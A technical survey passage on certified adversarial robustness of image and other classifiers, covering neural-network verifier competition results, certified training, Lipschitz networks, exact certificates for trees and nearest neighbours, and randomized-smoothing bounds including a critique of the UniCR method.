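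| Networks | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
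| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | about 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | up to 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The benchmark's CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets exclude images that simple linear bounds could certify, so the share solved in each set covers only difficult cases.

The CIFAR-100 results show how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, uses linear bounds with adjusted slopes but never splits. It and α,β-CROWN each found 33 counterexamples, but SuperSimple proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Across the main track, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982.

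A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. In some of these, the attacker can change only one pixel, so most ReLUs cannot switch on or off. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, with two or three layers and about 60% accuracy, and the attacker can change each colour value by at most 1/255. Yet α,β-CROWN left 38.5% of those problems unsolved, about the same as in 2025 (37.5%). The BEiT-L classifier used with diffusion denoisers has roughly 300 million parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the larger of these transformers. Verifying pretrained transformers of that size, with every input value free to change, is still far beyond these methods.

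### Wrong answers from verifiers

White-box certificates depend on software that can contain mistakes, and those mistakes are hard to count. Ladner and colleagues combine wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so their totals of 94 for the tool NeuralSAT and 1 for α,β-CROWN don't count false proofs separately. The largest total, 955, is for a new tool, whose author attributes it to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

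The 2025 results on the CIFAR-100 networks contain a clearer case. The tool NNV came first with claimed proofs for 190 of 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples on 29 of the same 200, so the tools can't both be right on at least 19 problems. NNV had no wrong answers under the strict rule for accepting counterexamples, but it had 19 when the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth for rounding. The likely cause is a mode of NNV that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which its developers state openly. Another entrant, SobolBox, estimates the range of outputs by sampling, and its developer describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 wrong answers from it under the strict rule and 437 under the tolerant one.

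For the same reason, one result from 2026 needs confirmation. A tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, of which α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. The benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly all images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) records a precedent on the same benchmark. The makers of a tool called Marabou note that it passed the transformer problems to a commercial optimiser, which could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

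Vibecheck took second place in 2026. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it solved 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong answer. Neither that record nor a long history of careful development proves that a verifier has no bugs. In the long term, the organisers want to require each positive answer to come with a written proof that a much simpler program could check.

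### Training a network to be provable

Most networks are hard to certify because they weren't trained to be certifiable. For each training image, certified training computes guaranteed ranges for the class scores over the perturbation set and penalises the network for the worst scores in those ranges. Interval propagation usually supplies the ranges, since it takes little more computation than running the network twice. Training then pushes the weights towards values for which even intervals are fairly tight. This lowers accuracy on clean images, so a popular method called MTL-IBP combines the interval penalty with one from the strongest attack it can find, and lets the designer choose the balance.

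Kaulen contributed six convolutional networks trained in this way to the 2026 competition. The table shows four of them. The last column gives the share of 10,000 test images that α,β-CROWN could not decide within 1,000 seconds per image.

| Data and l-infinity radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
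| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At radius 2/255, the wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but the images the verifier left undecided could reverse the order. If all of them were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. Certified accuracy here therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network. Across all six networks, the undecided cases took about 35 days of computing time.

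All six networks were trained and certified only for l-infinity balls, and training for several norms at once is a separate problem. The set-up also requires training the network from scratch, which excludes most large pretrained models.

### Networks with a built-in limit on change

Some designers choose an architecture for which the certificate is almost free. A network has a Lipschitz bound L if moving the input by a distance r moves its list of class scores by at most L·r. In Euclidean distance, the difference between two scores can then shrink by at most √2·L·r, so the certified radius is

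margin / (√2·L).

With a margin of 1 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.71, and computing it takes only one ordinary run of the network.

Finding a small L is difficult. Multiplying the bounds of the individual layers gives a valid value, but for an ordinary network it is usually far too large. Ten layers that can each double a distance give L = 1,024 and a radius of about 0.0007. Designers therefore build layers that never stretch distances, for instance by using rotation-like (orthogonal) weight matrices or by dividing each matrix by its largest stretch factor. Many also replace ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, with an operation that sorts pairs of values and so loses no distance information.

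The proof requires every layer to stay within its limit in one norm, usually l2. Giving a finished network this property requires changing its weights. Standard attention has no finite L when inputs are unbounded, because it multiplies variables together and its slopes grow with their size. Transformers that use it therefore need modified attention or bounded inputs.

### Trees, neighbours and stumps

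Classifiers that aren't neural networks need different algorithms, and some can be certified exactly. A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold at each step and ends at a leaf that holds a score, so each leaf covers a box in the input space. For a single tree, the certifier checks every leaf whose box overlaps the perturbation set.

Practical models add the scores of hundreds of trees, and the input that reaches the lowest-scoring leaf of one tree may be unable to reach the lowest-scoring leaf of another. Suppose one tree gives 2 if x is below 0.4 and −1 otherwise, and a second gives −1 if x is below 0.3 and 2 otherwise. Adding the two minima gives −2, but no x is both below 0.3 and at least 0.4, and the true minimum is 1.

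One exact method writes this problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each threshold test and each leaf gets one of these variables, and constraints make the chosen leaves agree with the test results. A solver then finds the smallest input change that flips the predicted class. In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of trees.

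A faster method relies on the fact that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a point. The method links two leaves from different trees whenever their boxes overlap inside the perturbation set. Any possible outcome is then a clique, a set of leaves that are all linked to each other, with one leaf from each tree. Searching all cliques would again take too long, so the method divides the trees into small groups, finds the lowest total in each group and adds these minima. The true minimum can't be lower than that sum, so the certificate is sound, though no longer exact. The argument fails for trees that test weighted sums of features, because their leaves aren't boxes.

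A nearest-neighbour classifier returns the class of the closest training example. To change its answer, an attacker must bring the input closer to some example b of another class than to every example a of the original class. With Euclidean distance, the squared terms on both sides cancel, and each of these conditions becomes linear in the attacker's change. For each b, a standard convex optimiser can find the smallest change that meets all of them, and the smallest result over all b is the exact robust radius. A quicker lower bound uses a single a for each b and takes the distance from x to the plane halfway between them:

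(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖).

The attacker's norm appears only in the quantity the optimiser minimises, so the same method gives exact l1, l2 and l-infinity radii. When several neighbours vote, the number of combinations to check grows quickly. If the classifier measures distance between features that a neural network extracts, the conditions are no longer linear in the input and the method doesn't apply.

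Decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, allow a white-box form of randomized smoothing. If a model adds up the scores of many stumps and the defender adds independent noise to each feature, the contributions of different features are independent. A program can then compute the exact distribution of their sum by adding one feature at a time, with scores rounded to a grid to keep the number of possible sums manageable. For example, if three stumps on different features each vote for class A with probability 0.9, the majority vote is A with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 0.972. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the certified l2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.972), or about 1.91σ.

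This calculation draws no samples, so it has no failure probability and no ceiling on the radius. It also works for any noise that is independent across features, and changing the noise distribution can give a radius in a different norm. The calculation requires each stump to use only one feature. In a deeper tree, one path can test several features, so their contributions are no longer independent and this exact sum no longer applies.

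## How does the choice of noise decide which norms can be certified?

Gaussian noise certifies Euclidean balls, and other noise distributions certify sets of other shapes. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) relates the noise to the shape through a quantity called the growth function, which applies to any noise distribution and any perturbation added to the input.

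Suppose a region of input space has probability p under the noise distribution q centered at the input x. If an attacker moves the input to x + v, the noise moves with it and the region's probability changes. The growth function G(p, v) is the highest probability that any region with initial probability p can have after the move. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, G(p, v) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖v‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal CDF.

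Suppose the base classifier returns class A on a share p_A of the noisy copies, so that all other classes together have 1 − p_A. The smoothed classifier returns A throughout a perturbation set if

G(1 − p_A, v) < 1/2

for every change v in the set, which can have any shape. The difficulty lies in computing G. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the region that gains the most, but for most noise distributions that region has a complicated boundary in thousands of dimensions, and its probability is hard to calculate. Researchers have therefore developed several ways to bound G from above, which differ in how widely they apply and how much of the radius they lose.

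### Differential privacy

The first of these bounds came from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any single record. The publisher adds random noise, so that changing one record hardly changes the distribution of the output. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treat the input as the database and its pixels as the records. They require that, for any set S of outputs and any two inputs x and x' that differ by an allowed change,

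P(output in S at x) ≤ e^a · P(output in S at x') + b,

where a and b are numbers that depend on the noise and on the size of the change. If the noisy input satisfies this inequality, so does anything computed from it, including the answer of an arbitrary classifier. Class A then stays ahead of a rival with vote share p_B if

p_A > e^(2a) · p_B + (1 + e^a) · b.

For Laplace noise, this test gives a smaller radius than the exact one. The Laplace density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/λ), where ‖z‖₁ is the l1 norm of the noise z and λ sets the scale. An l1 change of size r alters the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(r/λ), so a = r/λ and b = 0. The certified l1 radius is then (λ/2) ln(p_A/p_B). For vote shares p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, this is 2.30λ, while the exact radius is 3.91λ.

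The loss comes from using the inequality twice, once to lower A's share and once to raise the rival's, as if both could reach their limits together. Applying it once, to all the classes other than A, does better. Their total share can't exceed e^(r/λ)(1 − p_A), and this stays below one half as long as

r < λ ln( 1 / (2(1 − p_A)) ),

which is the exact radius. Gaussian noise doesn't allow this repair. The ratio between two shifted Gaussian densities has no upper limit, so b has to be positive and the inequality itself is loose. At p_A = 0.99, the test of Lecuyer and colleagues certifies an l2 radius of 0.55σ, while the exact radius is 2.33σ.

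Lecuyer and colleagues also allow the noise to be added after an early layer of the network instead of at the input. The designer then has to limit how much the layers before the noise can amplify a change to the input, and scale the noise to match. This version needs access to the network's structure, so the certificate is no longer black-box.

### Limits on how far the noise can move

A more flexible approach measures the distance between two noise distributions with an f-divergence. This applies a convex function f to the ratio of the two densities at each point and averages the result over one of the distributions. The value is zero when the distributions are identical. The best-known example, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, uses f(t) = t ln t.

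Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, built a general certificate on such measures. It has two steps:

1. Find the largest divergence that any allowed change can produce between the original noise and the shifted noise.
2. Among all distributions within that divergence of the original noise, find the one that gives the wrong classes the highest probability. If that probability is below one half, certify the input.

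The second step searches over all distributions on images, but it reduces to a small problem because only the total probability of the wrong classes matters. The worst distribution multiplies the density by one factor where the classifier is wrong and by another where it is right. The dual problem has one multiplier for each divergence in use and a few other unknowns, regardless of how many pixels the image has, so a standard convex optimiser solves it quickly.

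For Gaussian noise and a single KL limit, the answer is a formula. An l2 change of size r produces a divergence of r²/(2σ²). Raising the wrong classes from 1 − p_A to one half takes a divergence of at least −½ ln(4p_A(1 − p_A)). The certified radius is therefore

σ √( −ln(4p_A(1 − p_A)) ).

This radius is smaller than the exact one because most distributions within the divergence limit aren't shifted copies of the noise, so no attacker could produce them. The table compares l2 radii for Gaussian noise and two classes. The third row uses Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a limiting case, and shows the largest radius over the family.

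| Bound | Radius at p_A = 0.9 | Radius at p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 0.39σ | 0.55σ |
| KL divergence | 1.01σ | 1.80σ |
| Rényi divergence | 1.03σ | 1.91σ |
| Exact | 1.28σ | 2.33σ |

*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) compares more divergences and ranks KL below chi-squared. For two classes, this ranking comes from an error. The paper lists the KL divergence between the two Gaussians as r²/σ², twice its true value, although its own Rényi formula gives r²/(2σ²) in the KL limit. With the correct value, KL and chi-squared give identical radii.

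The method would be exact if it used the whole family of hockey-stick divergences at once, with f(t) = max(t − k, 0) for every k. But these divergences are hard to compute for most noise, and according to Yang and colleagues, the framework's inventors used them only for Gaussian noise. The first step is also restrictive, because someone has to work out by hand how much divergence each kind of change can cause. For noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖_p), the inventors could do this only when the attacker used the same lp norm.

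The method is still useful where exact calculation is infeasible. *CRFL* (2021) covers federated learning, where many participants train one model together and some may plant hidden triggers in it. It adds noise to the model's weights and obtains a simple formula from KL divergence. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) covers attackers who alter the training data. Its smoothing combines several random changes to the data, which makes the density ratio too complicated for an exact test.

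### Optimising over every possible classifier

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, treat the search for the worst classifier with the observed vote share as an optimisation problem over all functions with values between 0 and 1. Its dual form provides a bound for every number t ≥ 0:

share of A at x + v ≥ t·p_A − ∫ max(0, t·q(z) − q(z − v)) dz.

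The integral of t·q(z) − q(z − v) over any region, including the one where the classifier answers A, can't exceed the integral of its positive part over the whole space. Any t therefore gives a sound certificate, and a program can search for the t that gives the best one. The resulting bound is exact if the same change v is the attacker's best choice for every t. Zhang and colleagues show that this condition holds for the cases they study, and they recover the exact Laplace and Gaussian formulas.

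For other noise, the integral usually has no formula, so it is estimated by sampling. A sound certificate must then use the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval. The framework could also produce larger radii if more were known about the base classifier than its vote share. The search could then exclude functions that contradict this information, which may raise the lowest possible share of A and cannot lower it.

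Zhang and colleagues used this freedom to redesign the noise. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise has about the same length, roughly 55σ for a 32 by 32 colour image, so almost none of it falls near the original picture. They multiplied the density by ‖z‖^(−k), which pulls the noise towards the centre and should make the noisy pictures easier to classify. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy from 41% to 42% at l1 radius 1.0, and from 37% to 39% at l2 radius 1.0.

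Yang and colleagues dispute the explanation. When they held the variance fixed, the extra factor only reduced the radii, and after tuning, l2 results on CIFAR-10 matched but did not exceed those of Gaussian noise. Gains of one or two points could also come from tuning one more parameter, so the case for concentrated noise is weak.

### Slicing the noise, or moving it in small steps

Yang and colleagues contributed two methods. The level-set method divides the noise distribution into surfaces of equal density. These are spheres around the input for Gaussian noise, diamonds for Laplace noise, and cubes for noise whose density depends only on the largest entry. The region that gains the most probability from a shift consists of the points where the shifted density is at least some multiple of the original one. On each surface, this is the part that lies inside a shifted copy of another surface.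 When the surfaces are spheres, that part is a spherical cap, whose area is easy to calculate. Adding up the caps gives the region's probability before and after the shift.

A program can build a lookup table once for a list of radii. For each radius r, it finds the worst-case region whose probability rises to exactly one half when the noise shifts by r, and records the region's probability before the shift. To certify an input, it looks up the largest radius whose recorded value is at least 1 − p_A. The result is exact only if the calculation uses the attacker's best direction. For spherical noise and an l2 attacker, all directions are equivalent. In less symmetric cases, a calculation for one direction gives only an upper limit on the robust radius, and a certificate requires a lower limit.

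The differential method covers more kinds of noise. Let g(p) be the fastest rate at which any region of probability p can gain probability as the noise starts to move, per unit of distance in the attacker's norm. While the attacker moves the input from x to x + v, the share of the wrong classes can grow no faster than g allows. To rise from 1 − p_A to one half, it needs a distance of at least

R = ∫ dp / g(p), with p running from 1 − p_A to 1/2.

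Finding g is often simple, because for an lp attacker only the corners of the ball matter. For l1, a corner is a change to a single entry. When Laplace noise moves along one entry, its density rises at a relative rate of 1/λ at every point ahead of the centre and falls at the same rate at every point behind it. Half of the noise lies ahead, so a region with probability p ≤ 1/2 can lie entirely in that half and gain probability at a rate of p/λ. With g(p) = p/λ, the integral is λ ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))), which is again the exact Laplace radius.

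The differential method allows the worst-case region to change at each stage of the move, whereas a real classifier has one fixed region, so the radii it certifies can be slightly smaller than necessary. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on noise with density proportional to exp(−√d·‖z‖₂), where d is the number of input values. The differential method gave slightly smaller radii for d = 2 and d = 4, but they could see no difference for d = 32 or d = 1,024. Together, the two methods produced radii for more than twenty pairs of noise and norm, including Laplace noise against l-infinity changes, which the f-divergence framework didn't cover.

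### Uniform noise against l1 changes

Noise drawn uniformly from a cube gives the shortest derivation of all. Each input value receives an independent random number between −λ and λ, so the noisy copies of x fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. An attacker who adds v slides the cube. In the part where the old and new cubes overlap, the density is unchanged. The wrong classes can gain only in the part of the new cube that lies outside the old one, and in the worst case they gain all of it:

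G(p, v) = p + (share of the new cube outside the old one),

up to a maximum of 1.

Along entry i, the cubes overlap over a fraction 1 − |v_i|/(2λ) of the side. The overlapping share of the volume is the product of these fractions, which is at least 1 − ‖v‖₁/(2λ). With λ = 1, for example, changing one entry by 0.5 moves a quarter of the cube outside, while changing two entries by 0.25 each moves 1 − 0.875², or 23.4%. Concentrating the change on one entry is therefore the attacker's best choice, and an l1 change of size r moves at most r/(2λ) of the cube outside. The certificate holds if 1 − p_A + r/(2λ) is below one half, which gives the radius

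R = 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

This formula is exact, because a change to a single entry reaches the bound. Yang and colleagues credit it to *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019).

The scale λ means something different for each distribution, so a fair comparison gives each distribution the same standard deviation σ per input value. Then λ is √3·σ for uniform noise and σ/√2 for Laplace noise. The table also includes Gaussian noise, whose l1 radius is the same as its l2 radius.

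| Vote share p_A | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35σ | 0.25σ | 0.16σ |
| 0.9 | 1.39σ | 1.28σ | 1.14σ |
| 0.99 | 1.70σ | 2.33σ | 2.77σ |

Of the noise types compared, uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is close and the smallest when it is nearly unanimous. Laplace noise gives a larger radius than uniform noise once the vote share exceeds about 94%. Uniform noise can't certify more than 1.73σ even with a unanimous vote, because a larger change to one entry can move more than half of the noise cube outside its original bounds. The Laplace radius is limited only by sampling, to about 6.3σ with 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.1%.

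### The best shape for each norm

A uniform distribution can fill any shape, but some shapes resist an attacker better than others. For a very small shift, the volume that moves outside the original shape is the length of the shift times the area of the shadow the shape casts in the direction of the shift. Among shapes of the same volume, the best one minimizes the largest value of this product over all changes of size 1 available to the attacker.

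The table gives these products for three shapes of volume 1 and an input with 3,072 values. The figures for the ball and the diamond are close approximations that hold in high dimensions.

| Shape of the noise | l1 attacker, changing one entry | l-infinity attacker, changing every entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1 | 3,072 |
| Ball | 1.65 | 91 |
| Diamond | 2.72 | 120 |

The cube is the best of the three noise shapes against l1 attacks. The diamond, which is the shape of Laplace noise, is the worst, even though it matches the shape of an l1 ball. An l1 attacker does the most damage by moving along a single axis, and the cube's projection in that direction is unusually small. An l-infinity attacker moves along the cube's long diagonal, where the projection is much larger.

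Yang and colleagues found that the same problem appears in the physics of crystals. A crystal settles into the shape with the least surface energy for its volume, and the energy of each face depends on its direction. George Wulff proposed a rule for this shape, which mathematicians call a Wulff crystal, in 1901. In smoothing, the attacker's norm corresponds to the surface energy. The Wulff crystal is a cube for l1 and a sphere for l2. For l-infinity it is a rhombus in two dimensions and a twelve-sided solid in three, and it has no simple description in higher dimensions. In high dimensions, a sphere does almost as well, though Yang and colleagues support this with a heuristic calculation and numerical checks, not a complete proof.

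The result extends to noise that isn't uniform by comparing distributions whose surfaces of equal density enclose the same volumes. Among these, the distribution with surfaces shaped like the Wulff crystal has the best growth rate g at p = 1/2, so the theorem covers only inputs that the smoothed classifier barely gets right. This limit matters because the ranking can change at higher vote shares. Compared with Laplace noise, whose surfaces are diamonds, cube-shaped noise certifies a radius more than twice as large at a vote share of 60%, but more than a third smaller at 99%.

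Experiments on CIFAR-10 agreed with the predicted shapes for l2 and l-infinity. Several kinds of spherical noise performed about as well as Gaussian noise against l2, and spherical noise performed better than cubic or diamond-shaped noise against l-infinity. However, a sphere may not be the best shape for l-infinity at the vote shares that occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues tried a density that combines two norms, proportional to ‖z‖_∞^(−k)·exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ²)). On CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, it certified 32% of images, compared with 25% for Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, they obtained no useful l-infinity certificates with either kind of noise.

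### The gain from uniform noise in practice

The clearest test of the theory is against l1 perturbations. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each kind of noise at a range of strengths, and certified every model with 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.1%. The table shows their 2020 figures for the best certified accuracy over all strengths.

| l1 radius | Laplace | Uniform | Uniform with stability training |
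|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 55% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 49% | 55% |
| 2.0 | 26% | 42% | 48% |
| 4.0 | 14% | 25% | 39% |

Stability training penalises the network when its class probabilities for a noisy copy differ from those for the clean image. The table has no Laplace model trained this way, so the effect of the noise alone at radius 1.0 is the difference between 40% and 49%. On CIFAR-10, with a different network, the difference was larger, between 39% and 59%. Part of the gap at the largest radii may come from the search over noise strengths, which went up to σ = 3.5 for uniform noise but stopped at 1.5 for Laplace.

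At radius 1.0, these accuracies are higher than Cohen and colleagues' l2 result, but the guarantee is weaker because the l1 ball lies inside the l2 ball of the same radius and contains far fewer of the changes that spread over many pixels.

The radius formula explains only part of uniform noise's advantage over Laplace noise. Yang and colleagues found that networks also learn to classify images with uniform noise more accurately than images with Laplace or Gaussian noise of the same variance, and they attribute much more of the gain to this effect than to the larger radii. The size of the effect depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, a plain fully connected network was equally accurate under all three kinds of noise, AlexNet (an early convolutional network) was more accurate with uniform noise, and a modern residual network benefited even more.

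To find out why uniform noise is easier to learn, Yang and colleagues applied a fixed, random-looking rotation that mixes all the input values. Uniform noise kept some of its advantage when they rotated only the images, but lost it when they rotated only the noise. Rotating the cube from which the noise is drawn changes neither its volume nor its variance, so neither can explain the advantage. They conclude that it comes from an interaction between the noise, the images and the convolutional layers, which the theory of growth functions doesn't describe.

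## Can the certificate be computed automatically for any noise and any norm?

Each method in the previous section needs new mathematics for each pair of noise and norm, usually to find the attacker's best direction. *UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) proposes to automate this work. It claims certificates for any input, any classifier, any lp norm and any noise with a continuous density. A designer would only have to enter the density to get the radius.

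### From a density to a boundary

UniCR starts from the same question as the Gaussian proof. If class A has vote share p_A around the input and an attacker adds a change δ, how low can A's share fall? The Neyman–Pearson lemma answers this through the ratio between the shifted and the original noise density. Let q be the density of the noise. For a given δ, the program takes three steps:

1. Draw many noise samples z and compute q(z − δ)/q(z) for each.
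2. Choose a threshold t so that a share p_A of these ratios is at most t. The worst-case classifier returns A exactly where the ratio is at most t.
3. Compute q(z)/q(z + δ) for each sample, which is the same ratio measured around the altered input. The share of these values that is at most t is the lowest vote share A can have after the attack.

The ratio is a single number for each sample, so the program doesn't need to represent the worst region's shape in thousands of dimensions. It also doesn't run the classifier in these steps, because they depend on the classifier only through p_A.

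With two classes, the change δ is safe if A keeps more than half the votes. The robustness boundary, as Hong and colleagues call it, is the set of changes that leave A with exactly half. With more classes, a second threshold gives the highest share a rival can reach, and the boundary lies where the two shares are equal. For Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and p_A = 0.99, a change of length 1 leaves A with at least 91% of the votes, and a change of length 2.33 can leave it with only half. The boundary is therefore a sphere of radius 2.33, which agrees with the exact formula.

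The boundary doesn't depend on the attacker's norm. The certified radius in a given norm is the distance in that norm from the centre to the nearest point of the boundary. UniCR looks for this point with two nested searches. The inner search finds how far away the boundary is in a given direction. It finds one length at which A keeps its majority and another at which A loses it, then repeatedly halves the interval between them until the two shares are almost equal. The outer search is a particle-swarm search, which moves a group of trial perturbations. Each moves towards the best position it has visited and the best that any member of the group has visited, where the best position is the one for which the boundary is closest in the attacker's norm. UniCR reports the smallest distance it finds as the certified radius.

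### What happens when the search misses

The search finds one change that reaches the boundary, but a certificate requires proof that no shorter change does. If the search misses the shortest change, the reported radius is too large, and the program certifies inputs whose labels an attacker could flip. The level-set method of Yang and colleagues has the same risk when the noise has too little symmetry. In Zhang and colleagues' dual bound, however, a poor search only makes the radius smaller.

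Laplace noise against an l2 attacker shows how large the error could be. At p_A = 0.99, an attacker who changes a single value must change it by 2.77σ. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over thousands of values needs an l2 change of only 1.64σ. In that case the log density ratio is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is nearly normal, and the calculation becomes the Gaussian one with σ replaced by the Laplace scale, σ/√2. A search that tried only single-value changes would overstate the radius by about 70%.

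The inner search can also go wrong, because "any continuous density" includes noise with several separate peaks. One example is one-dimensional noise with three equal, narrow peaks at −10, 0 and 10. A shift of 5 leaves no overlap with the original noise, so even a unanimous vote can flip. A shift of 10 moves two of the three peaks onto original peaks, so a class that won unanimously keeps at least two thirds of the vote. A binary search that starts at 10 would find that length safe, search further out and miss the unsafe lengths closer in. Hong and colleagues list no noise distributions with separate peaks, but their general claim covers them.

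Hong and colleagues assume in their statistical analysis that the search finds the optimum, and they acknowledge in an appendix that UniCR "may not strictly satisfy certified robustness all the time". They argue that the error is negligible in practice. Their radii are close to those given by the known formulas for Gaussian noise against l2 and l-infinity, for Laplace noise against l1, and for two other families that Yang and colleagues analysed. They also expect symmetry to help, so they start the swarm from changes to a single value, or from equal changes to all values when the norm is l-infinity.

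The match with known formulas is a weak test, since those starting points are already the worst directions in the main cases compared. Their results on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, allow a harder test. They trained networks with noise whose density for each pixel is proportional to exp(−|z/α|^β), with α chosen so that σ = 1. Setting β = 1 gives Laplace noise and β = 2 gives Gaussian noise. For a change spread evenly over many pixels, the l2 radius is Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√I, where I is the average squared slope of the log-density. The table compares this radius with the reported "robustness score", the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, with both given relative to Gaussian noise.

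| Exponent β | Calculated l2 radius | Reported l2 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 1 (Laplace) | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 2 (Gaussian) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The scores also depend on how well each network handles its noise, so we shouldn't expect an exact match, but the agreement is good evidence that the swarm found the evenly spread changes. The l-infinity scores are less reassuring. For Gaussian noise, the l-infinity radius is exactly the l2 radius divided by √d, which is 28 for pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. The reported Gaussian scores are 2.198 for l2 and 0.0879 for l-infinity, and the second is about 12% above 2.198/28. The cause may be the search or the way Hong and colleagues computed the area under the curve.

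They also attacked the certified images with six kinds of perturbation, scaled to exactly the certified radius, and no prediction changed. This is weak evidence that the radii are correct. A real network is usually robust well beyond its certified radius, so the attacks would probably have failed even if the radii had been too large. The older methods in the comparison, including those with exact formulas, also scored 100%.

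### The error from estimating the boundary

Even if the search always found the right direction, the program would still have to allow for sampling error. Steps 2 and 3 use estimated distributions of the density ratio. Hong and colleagues bound the error with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which states that an estimated distribution function based on n samples is off by more than Δ somewhere with probability at most

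2·exp(−2nΔ²).

They set Δ to 0.1 and correctly conclude that about 400 samples give a confidence close to 1. But this is only the confidence that each estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one, and they don't subtract this error from the radius. A program that accounted for this error would choose t at an estimated share of 0.89 instead of 0.99, and would require A to keep an estimated 60% of the votes instead of 50%. For Gaussian noise, this would reduce the radius at p_A = 0.99 from 2.33σ to 0.97σ.

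With Δ = 0.001, the loss would be small and the radius would be 2.29σ. But to keep the failure probability at 0.001, n has to be ln(2,000)/(2 × 0.001²), or about 3.8 million samples for each estimated distribution. Hong and colleagues used 1,000 on ImageNet, for which the same inequality guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.06. Drawing millions of samples is feasible because the classifier doesn't have to run on them, although at 150,528 values per picture a single check would take about 570 billion random numbers. Even then, there would be no proof that the search finds the shortest change.

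UniCR finds the radius in less than 10 seconds per image. With fixed noise, a program could instead look it up in a table prepared in advance, because the radius depends on the image only through the vote shares. The method is therefore convenient for screening noise distributions before anyone attempts a derivation. It can also disprove a claimed radius by finding a shorter change that flips the worst-case classifier. Hong and colleagues use it mainly to judge that existing radii are too small. They find this for Lecuyer and colleagues' differential-privacy radius, and an exact calculation confirms it. They find the same for Yang and colleagues' radius for Pareto noise, but this is less certain. UniCR would also report a larger radius if its search missed a direction in which a shorter change flips the worst-case classifier.

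### Fitting the noise

Since UniCR accepts any density, a program can also adjust the noise to make the radius larger. Hong and colleagues do this in two ways. The first is to choose one noise distribution for the whole dataset and use it in both training and certification. On MNIST, β = 0.75 scored best against l1, at 2.84 compared with 2.74 for Laplace noise. Against l2, β = 2.25 scored 2.208 and Gaussian noise 2.198. They conclude that Gaussian noise isn't optimal, but a difference of 0.4% on 1,000 images is too small to support that. For a given vote share, β = 2.25 gives a slightly smaller l2 radius than Gaussian noise of the same variance, so any real gain would have to come from the network's accuracy under noise.

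The second way keeps a network trained on standard noise and fits new noise to each test image. The program starts from the training noise, changes α or β by a small step, and keeps the change if the radius grows. The table shows certified accuracy on 500 test images.

| Data and norm | Radius | Standard noise | Noise fitted to each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l1 | 0.5 | 39.2% | 45.8% |
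| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.5 | 38.6% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 1.0 | 17.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 8/255 | 5.6% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet, l2 | 0.5 | 58.8% | 62.6% |
| ImageNet, l2 | 2.5 | 0% | 2.0% |

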